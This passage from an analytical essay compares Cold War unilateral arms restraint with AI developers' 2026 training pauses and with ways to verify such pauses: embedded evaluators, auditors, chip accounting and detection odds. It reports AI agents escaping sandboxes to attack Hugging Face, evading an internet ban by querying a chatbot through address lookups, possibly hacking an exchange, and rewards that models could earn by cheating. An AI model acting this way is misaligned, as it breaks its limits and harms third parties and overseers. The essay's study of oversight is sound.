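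Bush had also prepared the other side for his announcement better than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in the morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill can't tell whether this advance notice, the leaders' good relationship or the size of the cuts did most to convince the Soviet side.

The pledges never formally ended, and no treaty has replaced them. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises. Outsiders have had no good way to settle the dispute because there are no agreed figures or inspections.

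### The ban that the Soviet Union broke in secret

In November 1969, President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. The United States then destroyed its stocks, converted its weapons facilities to other uses, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of them. Soviet officials submitted their own draft of a ban in 1971, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year. It prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but included no routine inspections.

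Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. His advisers had concluded that they were slow and unpredictable, and the National Security Council judged that their value for retaliation was "not great". The United States also kept its nuclear and chemical weapons. Misjudging Soviet intentions would therefore have done little harm to its military position.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and defectors revealed the scale of the program only years later. Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

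A missile silo or a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for something else, but a laboratory that grows dangerous microbes may be making either weapons or vaccines. The breach also never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, since the United States could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It was still dangerous, and the people it is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. A developer that secretly continued risky training might similarly endanger everyone without winning the race.

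Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union cheated. One explanation is that its military didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Bidgood and Revill cite later interviews suggesting that the military would have rejected American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them, and some Russian scholars still maintain that American weapons research continued after 1969. If so, even costly, public restraint failed to persuade the Soviet military. It may also have wanted the weapons regardless and found it convenient to believe that the Americans were cheating.

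### Why some pauses held and others didn't

The pauses differed in how easily each state could have detected a breach by the other, how much a state could have gained by breaching in secret, and whether both states wanted restraint for their own reasons.

| Case | Could the other side see a breach? | What would a secret breach have gained? | Who wanted restraint anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes in the atmosphere, often not for small underground tests | Some progress on weapons, mostly smaller ones | Both at first, neither by mid-1961 |
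| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | Usually | Little, since the United States was testing openly | Only the Soviet Union |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Only in part | Extra short-range weapons when both sides were cutting theirs | Both |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly at all | A new weapon, but no escape from nuclear retaliation | The United States, but not the Soviet military |

Whether the governments wanted restraint anyway fits the results better than visibility alone. The United States refused to join a halt in 1985 that would have been fairly easy to monitor, yet in 1991 both sides made large cuts that neither could properly check. This reasoning risks being circular, because the best sign that a government wants restraint is often that it has shown some. But in 1969 and 1991, officials had recorded doubts about the weapons' value, or had begun to give the weapons up, before the announcements.

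Visibility seems to matter most when a government is tempted to cheat. The Soviet military wanted biological weapons and could hide them, so it built them. Soviet leaders may well have wanted to test nuclear weapons in 1960, but American intelligence thought the fear of exposure held them back. McDonnell, studying different cases, similarly finds that nuclear cooperation lasts longer when cheating is hard to conceal, when neither side expects to gain on the other, and when leaders are thinking years ahead.

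Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps may work better once the development of a weapon has leveled off. They advise governments to act when both sides are at a similar stage and to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They present this as a hypothesis because they have only three main cases. Still, it would explain why Bush got a response in eight days while Gorbachev got none in 19 months.

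Bunn and Holloway add that pledges have worked best when a government said exactly what it wanted in return and made its own restraint depend on getting it. This favors reciprocal pledges over unconditional ones. But the governments had often talked privately first, so the conditions may have worked partly because each side already knew what the other would accept. Khrushchev's unconditional cuts of more than two million troops between 1953 and 1961 worked poorly. The Eisenhower administration dismissed them as propaganda forced on him by a weak economy, much as Anthropic's critics dismissed the company's June 2026 call for a slowdown as advertising.

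### Where the comparison with companies fails

A rival can detect an underground nuclear test from another country by recording its seismic waves, but training an AI model leaves no such trace. Training uses electricity and computer chips, but so does serving millions of customers, so outsiders would need other ways to tell the two apart. In this respect, a training pause looks more like the biological weapons ban than like either test moratorium.

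AI companies leak more than the Soviet Union did, so a large secret project is harder to hide at a company. Researchers move between developers and talk to former colleagues, while Soviet weapons scientists could not leave to work for the American program. But a rumor from a new employee is poor evidence for deciding whether to pause. A developer that sought better evidence might be stealing trade secrets, whereas governments could routinely spy on each other's test sites.

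Companies also answer to courts and investors. An agreement between them to pause might break antitrust law, which did not constrain Kennedy and Khrushchev when they agreed to stop testing. A chief executive who paused for 19 months, as Gorbachev did, might face a shareholder revolt. But a government can order every company in its territory to stop and send inspectors to check. No authority could do that to the superpowers, so companies have a route to a verified pause that the Cold War rivals lacked.

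The greatest difference between these cases and AI is speed. In all four cases, a country that held back still had a nuclear arsenal and could survive being cheated for a while. The United States discovered the full extent of the Soviet biological program many years late and remained secure against a deliberate attack. AI developers are more like Schelling's countries with 10 missiles each, since a small amount of secret work can change who is ahead. AI capability also hasn't leveled off, so it is a poor match for the conditions of 1991.

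A developer three months ahead would end up 16 months behind if it paused for as long as Gorbachev did and its rival kept up its pace. A company could also pledge to pause while it is ahead and be behind when the pledge comes due, which would give it different reasons for keeping or breaking the pledge.

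## What rivals did when developers paused in 2026

AI companies have had far less practice at stopping than the Cold War powers had. But between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their training five times. Other developers either kept training or paused without announcing it.

A pause can influence a rival only if the rival hears of it in time to respond. Even then, the rival may pause for its own reasons. If two companies stop in the same month because each has just had an accident, neither has influenced the other.

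### OpenAI stops after a break-in

Anthropic made the first public move on June 4, when it called for an option to slow or pause frontier development, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported. The company announced no pause of its own, and under its proposal no developer would have to do anything until the others had agreed.

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing models, and hundreds had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-in the next day.

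OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety, so the June call had evidently not been enough to make it stop.

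The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out on July 28. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, later suggested that the letter deserved credit for the summer's pauses. The dates make this doubtful in OpenAI's case. The company had restricted its models about a week before the letter, and Altman said the break-in had forced it to pause training. The letter may have influenced how OpenAI described the pause, since the company adopted the word "pacing".

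Altman's remark was public by July 30, as Axios reported, so rivals knew about the pause while it was going on. But they did not know which training had stopped or for how long until OpenAI explained this on August 18, after the two-week pause had ended.

### A tripwire that slowed development

On August 7, after telling the White House, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Its safety framework required it to slow development of such a model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it would do so, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

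This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer acting on a published capability threshold. OpenAI tested its model under a written policy and accepted a delay when it could not show that the model was below the threshold. It also told its rivals immediately.

The response was only partial, however. Forlini says the framework committed OpenAI to pause development at this level, but some training of Astra continued under the new rules. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that "a significant number" of tasks and its largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs tested the safeguards. The company cited both Astra and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, so the tripwire may not account for the whole slowdown. It cannot have started the two-week pause, which began in July.

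A competitor might also have wondered how much OpenAI had slowed down. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, experiments per OpenAI researcher reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The experiments may have been smaller than usual, and some were presumably about safety. Still, a company that pauses its largest run can keep learning how to build the next model.

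Nick Moës, who runs the nonprofit The Future Society, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while others didn't, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Anthropic's first public response seemed to support his warning. On August 14, a week after the Astra announcement, it published a 186-page report. The company said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

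### Anthropic's undisclosed pause

Anthropic had probably paused some training by then. On August 31, 2026, the company revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models "for several weeks". These environments are sets of tasks on which a model practices. Most of the training had resumed by the announcement, but some environments still needed a manual review or a new monitoring tool.

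The company didn't say exactly when the pause began, only that it came after two sets of incidents. On July 30 it had reported three cases in which its models reached real computer systems during tests. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. The pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August, so it had very likely begun by August 14.

Anthropic's two statements do not contradict each other, because a company can stop some risky training without thinking it must pause its best models altogether. But someone at OpenAI who read the August 14 report would have thought that Anthropic was carrying on as normal. Suppose OpenAI would keep its largest run on hold only if it thought a rival was more likely than not to be slowing down as well. Anthropic's silence would then have pushed it towards resuming. Schelling's army has the same problem if it burns its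 bridges in fog, because the enemy cannot see that it has given up its retreat.

In the same post, Anthropic disclosed that it had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month in April. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These changes may have made its models safer, but competitors did not hear about the freeze until August, so it cannot have set an example for them before then.

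### Matching promises in September

By early September, leaders at both companies were talking publicly about slowing down. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on September 7, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd". He also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. By that argument, a developer that doubts its rivals have stopped has a reason to continue.

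Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was considering a slowdown, possibly together with other developers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). On September 11, he told Fortune that he expected the heads of the leading companies to make a plan together. He declined to give details of what he called private discussions.

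Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman replied within hours that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Constantin reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote, "Dario is right."

Altman's reply is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's pledge influenced another. He named the commitment he was copying and copied it the same day. He had been talking about a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay probably didn't convince him that one was needed, but it gave him something specific to agree to. However, he matched a promise to let outsiders in, and neither company had promised to stop training.

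### OpenAI stops again

Eight days later, another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during a test. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up website addresses. OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 and paused training of its most advanced models. An OpenAI manager, Micah Carroll, said the company had also stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems.

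This halt was wider than the one in July, and rivals learned about it within days. OpenAI gave no end date, saying only that training would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tried harder to break its own defenses. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued in August that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. That makes sense if the aim is safety, but a competitor would find it hard to plan around a halt that could last a week or three months and that only OpenAI could declare over.

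On September 28 OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

### The November delay

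Anthropic announced a six-week pretraining delay on November 30. The earlier pauses had followed an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred, but Amodei said this one did not. He could extend it if progress on safety was too slow.

He also disclosed two other delays. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

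Rivals learned about the pretraining delay while most of it was still to come, so they had time to respond. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no matching delay, but by December 5 only five days had passed, too few to conclude that none will follow.

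Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. A third thought Anthropic would lose too much trust for too small a gain. These are reasonable guesses about incentives, but readers could not use them to tell a real delay from a scheduled gap between training runs.

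The table compares the five pauses.

| Pause | What stopped, and for how long | Reason given | When rivals learned of it | Who outside could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | By July 30, with details on August 18 | Outside groups studied the break-in, not the pause |
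| OpenAI, August | Some work on Astra and the largest planned reinforcement learning run, with no end date | Astra's possible "critical" rating and the break-in | August 7 for Astra, August 18 for the run | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, around August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Incidents during tests | August 31 | Possibly METR, afterwards |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models, with no end date | The escape on September 20 | September 25 | Nobody named |
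| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment | November 30 | Embedded evaluators, in principle |

Only the Astra slowdown followed from a published tripwire. In the other cases, the companies decided at the time, and no rival could have predicted those decisions from the companies' safety frameworks.

Outsiders had more success investigating accidents than confirming pauses, because an attack, unlike a pause, leaves traces on somebody else's computers. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, which OpenAI had not disclosed. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's July incidents for eight weeks. Under the terms Anthropic set out, METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees,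 who had permission to share confidential information. That access might have shown whether training had stopped, but METR's job was to find out what had gone wrong.

### Words, procedures and slowdowns

Developers quickly made similar public statements. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter within hours, and by September Altman, Amodei and Musk had all publicly agreed that AI needed pacing. They gave up little by saying so. Anthropic distinguished between pacing within a company, which it said it was already doing, and pacing across the industry, which it thought should be "legible and verifiable".

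They also copied some procedures. After OpenAI brought in METR to examine its break-in, Anthropic arranged its own METR review. Both companies built automatic monitors for their training. OpenAI's is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. Anthropic's can block a model's attempt to escape before it happens. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring needed computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, so this was a real and lasting expense. But both companies had just had models reach systems they should not have touched, so each would have had a good reason to build a monitor even if the other had not.

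There is much less evidence that either company slowed down because the other had. Anthropic paused some training after OpenAI did, but it attributed the pause to its own incidents. OpenAI stopped in September because of an escape. When Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, Amodei did not present it as a response to OpenAI.

OpenAI influenced Anthropic in July by disclosing the break-in, not by pausing. Anthropic wrote that the disclosure had prompted it to investigate its own tests. It found three incidents, reported them, and paused some training. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have taken longer to investigate and therefore to pause. It might have paused in August anyway, because the AI Security Institute found its incident separately. Still, this is a fairly clear case of one company's disclosure slowing another down without a pledge. Anthropic did not have to trust OpenAI's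 intentions, because it could look for the same problem in its own records.

A pause may also make it easier for a rival to pause. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about six weeks to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could delay its training in November without falling behind. This would be a kind of influence, but it rewards the company that waits until its rival has problems, and nobody at Anthropic has confirmed it.

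Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also argues that by racing towards more powerful AI in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to copy both its safety practices and its racing. A six-week delay would have to offset some of Anthropic's influence on the race before it slowed anyone down.

### Google, Meta, xAI and China

The other developers took part mostly by signing or expressing agreement. By one count that thezvi reproduced, 199 employees of Google and Google DeepMind had signed the July letter on the day it came out, compared with 546 at Anthropic and 350 at OpenAI. Several senior people at Meta also signed. xAI was absent, and Musk's three-word comment in September did not commit the company to anything.

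Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers had not announced a training pause by September 2, when Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal one. The reports by Lotz and CyberScoop on the November delay mention restraint by OpenAI and Anthropic but no pause by the others. The lack of a known pause is weak evidence that they carried on at full speed, because Anthropic's pause was already under way in mid-August but not yet public.

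Meta is the most useful comparison because its accident had almost the same cause as Anthropic's July incidents. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company accidentally left the model connected to the internet, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic paused some training but Meta announced no pause, so an accident like this does not lead every company to pause, or at least not publicly.

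Chinese developers had little reason to respond to the pauses. Amodei puts American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of them, so a few weeks of delay gave them a chance to catch up. None of the pauses was conditional on China's behavior, so nothing a Chinese company did could have ended or prolonged one.

### Why the developers stopped

Accidents best explain the timing of the pauses. Three of the five came within days or weeks after a company discovered that its models had got into other people's systems. The Astra slowdown followed a test result, and only the November delay had no obvious trigger.

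Pressure from staff probably made the companies more willing to stop. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's September essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment research replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. An employer that depends on people with such views has a reason to slow down regardless of what its competitors do. But researchers had held these views for years, and the pauses began only after the break-in.

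The government also applied pressure. Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing. Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the evening before technology executives met President Trump. The meeting may better explain the timing of the announcement than the decision to hold back, since OpenAI had already stopped training its most advanced models the week before.

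Both companies were also preparing to sell shares for the first time. A company whose agents have hacked strangers needs to convince investors that it is in control, and announcing a pause may help. But it also needs to convince them that it will have the best model next year, and a pause makes that harder. Anthropic had completed its share sale 11 days before it publicized the November delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so the sale can't have been the reason for publicizing it. Having just raised $81 billion, the company could more easily afford to wait.

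Rivals and officials may suspect a different commercial motive. To Vima reports that David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that they want rules that would hold back their competitors. Someone who believes this will treat a voluntary delay as lobbying, particularly when it comes with a list of proposed laws, as it did in November. That person would learn very little about the danger from the delay.

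### How much time the delays bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay erases almost half of a three-month lead. It erases between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese rival that is 6 to 12 months behind.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, estimated a much smaller effect. By its model's median estimate, the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

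The main assumption is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and train existing models further. When pretraining starts, it should benefit from what they learned, and the company recovers some of the lost time.

The 14-day wait before using a new model in research has a larger estimated effect, although each wait is only a third as long.

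| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposed for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are also medians, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The forecasters assumed the wait would apply throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. For the longer wait, they also assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which they call generous.

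A short wait for each new model can add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that each new model lets researchers work 50% faster than the last. If they have to work with the old model for 14 days, they do what would have taken about 9 days with the new one, so they lose nearly 5 days. Over three models, they lose 14 days. The pretraining delay happens only once, but the wait recurs with each new model and wastes more time if the models are improving faster.

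Anthropic could drop its experimental 14-day rule at any time, or decide that a modest improvement doesn't count. The estimate of two to four weeks therefore applies only if the company keeps to the rule for as long as it matters.

Amodei is considering how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while the forecasters are estimating how much later the danger arrives. The two are connected because, if Anthropic's research continues almost as before, its own capabilities may also be delayed by days rather than weeks, even though customers will wait longer for the next model. In that case the delay sets Anthropic back less than Amodei suggests, and rivals have less reason to see it as a sacrifice. Halting research as well would have been a stronger signal and would have delayed the danger longer, but it would also have given rivals a better chance to get ahead.

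## What would have to be verified, and how much checking is enough

In early December 2026, a rival thinking of matching Anthropic's six-week delay had little more than the company's word that pretraining had not begun. To rely on a pause, a rival needs to know whether the developer has crossed its capability tripwire, whether the work it promised to stop has stopped, whether that work has moved elsewhere, such as to a cloud company's data center, and whether it has resumed.

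The hardest question to settle is whether a developer has crossed its tripwire, because that requires judging what a model can do. The other questions are about what chips and people are doing, so someone with enough access could answer them yes or no.

| Method | Tripwire crossed? | Named work stopped? | Moved elsewhere? | Resumed? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | An informed opinion | Yes, on systems they can see | Only if staff or records point to it | Yes, while they stay | At work in Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
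| Outside auditors | Whether the company ran its own tests properly | Yes, afterwards | Partly, from contracts and bills | Yes, afterwards | Due by December 31 |
| Compute records | No | Yes, for large runs | Not if they omit some chips | Yes, for large runs | Companies have them, but few outsiders see them |
| Chip-based measures | No | In principle | In principle, for chips that inspectors track | In principle | Mostly research projects |
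| Insider disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, but risky for the employee |
| State intelligence | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, from new buildings or chip shipments | Rarely | In use, but secret |

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Outside reviewers used to depend largely on what a company chose to send them. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

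Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees are on site with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

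METR began its first long assessment at Anthropic on August 12. Over eleven weeks, its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held some 15 interviews and examined internal data, including figures on training compute (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

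This access revealed a difference the public could not have known about between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty and called a figure above 2 plausible. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

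A team that can see data on training compute could probably also confirm that a large training run has stopped. But rivals would have to take the team's word for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a letter declining to give a British parliamentary committee the full text, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

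Anthropic says it can't publish some information, such as compute and training records, because it is commercially sensitive. But those are the records that would show whether training had stopped.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to checking a pause than it was to METR's assessment. Explaining how much AI has accelerated a company's research takes a lot of confidential evidence, but saying whether pretraining has started reveals little. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Monthly confirmation that a paused run is still paused ought to be acceptable on the same terms.

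Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly says it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR has been a critical reviewer, though. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small.

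The complaint about authority is harder to answer. A developer planning to break a pause could send the evaluators home first, much as the Soviet Union had American seismic equipment turned off before its 1987 test. Rivals could guard against this by agreeing in advance to treat a missing monthly statement as a breach.

OpenAI promised in September to admit evaluators too. By then METR had investigated how the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved, and it has also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Both jobs dealt with a particular problem, whereas checking a pause requires evaluators to stay until it ends.

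### Auditors and insiders

The White House accord of September 2026 also promised outside auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire them by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before those standards are settled.

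An auditor mostly reads records after the event. The records could show who approved a training run, whether the company followed its own testing procedure and whether its cloud bills fell during a pause. But an auditor who came once a year would discover a breach of a six-week pause long after it mattered.

Auditors also need a precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what AI companies say about safety is far too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. An auditor could check "we will start no pretraining run before February 1" but not "we are pacing responsibly." Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, would rather see outsiders produce and publish more evidence about the danger itself. Rivals could then study that evidence, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. This would help most in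 determining whether a developer has crossed its tripwire.

Employees may know the answers to all four questions, including whether the company has moved the work somewhere its evaluators can't see. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking many kinds of claims.

But employees have to be willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the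 manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company communicated about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whose account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an employee who discovers a secret training run has a new reason to hesitate before calling an evaluator.

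### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips to find out whether work has moved elsewhere, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while hidden data centers may be difficult to detect. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. How quickly a chip responds to servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted its private key could fake its responses.

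Inspectors who know where a developer's chips are also need to know how they are being used. One way to check is to account for chip time. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 95% of them. That leaves 3.6 million chip-hours unexplained. At that rate, the developer would need almost three months to hide a forbidden run of 10 million chip-hours.

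The accounts might also be false. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If 2% of the jobs are fake, rerunning 100 randomly chosen jobs gives inspectors an 87% chance of finding at least one fake. But they would need a data center that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A simpler approach is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. It could still send text answers to customers, but it couldn't exchange the huge amounts of data that a large training run requires. Inspectors would not have to see the developer's code.

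Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining, but several of the 2026 pauses concerned reinforcement learning, which is probably harder to detect because a model practicing tasks does much the same thing as a model serving customers. A developer that cheated could also spread the work over many small sites. Inspectors who ignored sites with fewer than 10,000 chips would miss twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, a total of 100,000 chips.

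In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of further research. In June 2026, Favaro and Clark still described the necessary checks as missing. Physical inspection can replace much of the missing technology, but a company can't require a competitor to open its data centers to inspection.

Governments can use spies and satellites without anyone's permission. A satellite can show that someone is building a data center but not what its chips will compute. An intelligence agency that learned of a secret training run might keep quiet to protect its source, so a company can't base a pledge on what its government may know.

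### Compute caps and capability tripwires

A compute cap limits how much computing a developer may use, and it is much easier to check than a capability tripwire. An inspector needs only the number of chips, their top speed and the dates they ran to calculate the most computing the developer could have done. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, it can't have used more than about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

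The capability measurements at Anthropic are far less certain. Bot Mutiny reports METR's best estimate that scores on a capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, just below the company's threshold of a doubling, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so a developer that wanted to continue could defend the lower figures in good faith.

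A developer may also change its own threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. A company could also revise a self-imposed cap, but it would find it harder to deny exceeding the old one.

A cap on training compute limits a model's capability only indirectly. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, a developer could build a much more capable model under the same cap, and the cap would have to fall by two-thirds to hold capability constant. A cap can also block a harmless large training run while allowing a small one that produces a dangerous model.

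Lifland prefers caps on the compute that developers use for AI research, and disagrees with Amodei about blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. A cap on research compute is harder to check than a cap on all compute, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments. The waiting periods that both men favor seem easier to check. An evaluator would have to find out when a model was finished and when researchers first used it to improve other models.

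A developer could also use both kinds of limit, stopping at an amount of compute that rivals can count and resuming only after evaluators have judged the model's capabilities.

### How likely detection has to be

Checking can deter cheating without catching every breach. Suppose a developer would gain 10 by secretly resuming during a joint pause, but would lose 30 if others found out. If the chance of detection is *p*, its average gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 25%, so any higher chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it would lose only 5 when caught, the chance of detection has to be above 10/15, or about 67%.

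A developer that expects only some bad publicity and a small fine is closer to the second case. The larger penalty is that its rivals resume development too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 0 if both pause, 5 if it races alone and −10 if both race. To deter cheating, detection then has to be more than one-third likely, provided that it comes before the cheat has profited.

Employees' fears can greatly affect these odds. Suppose five people know about a secret run and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 67%, which is just enough to deter even the developer that would lose 5. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does drops to 41%, and only a developer that would lose more than about 14 has a reason to comply.

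### Detection in time

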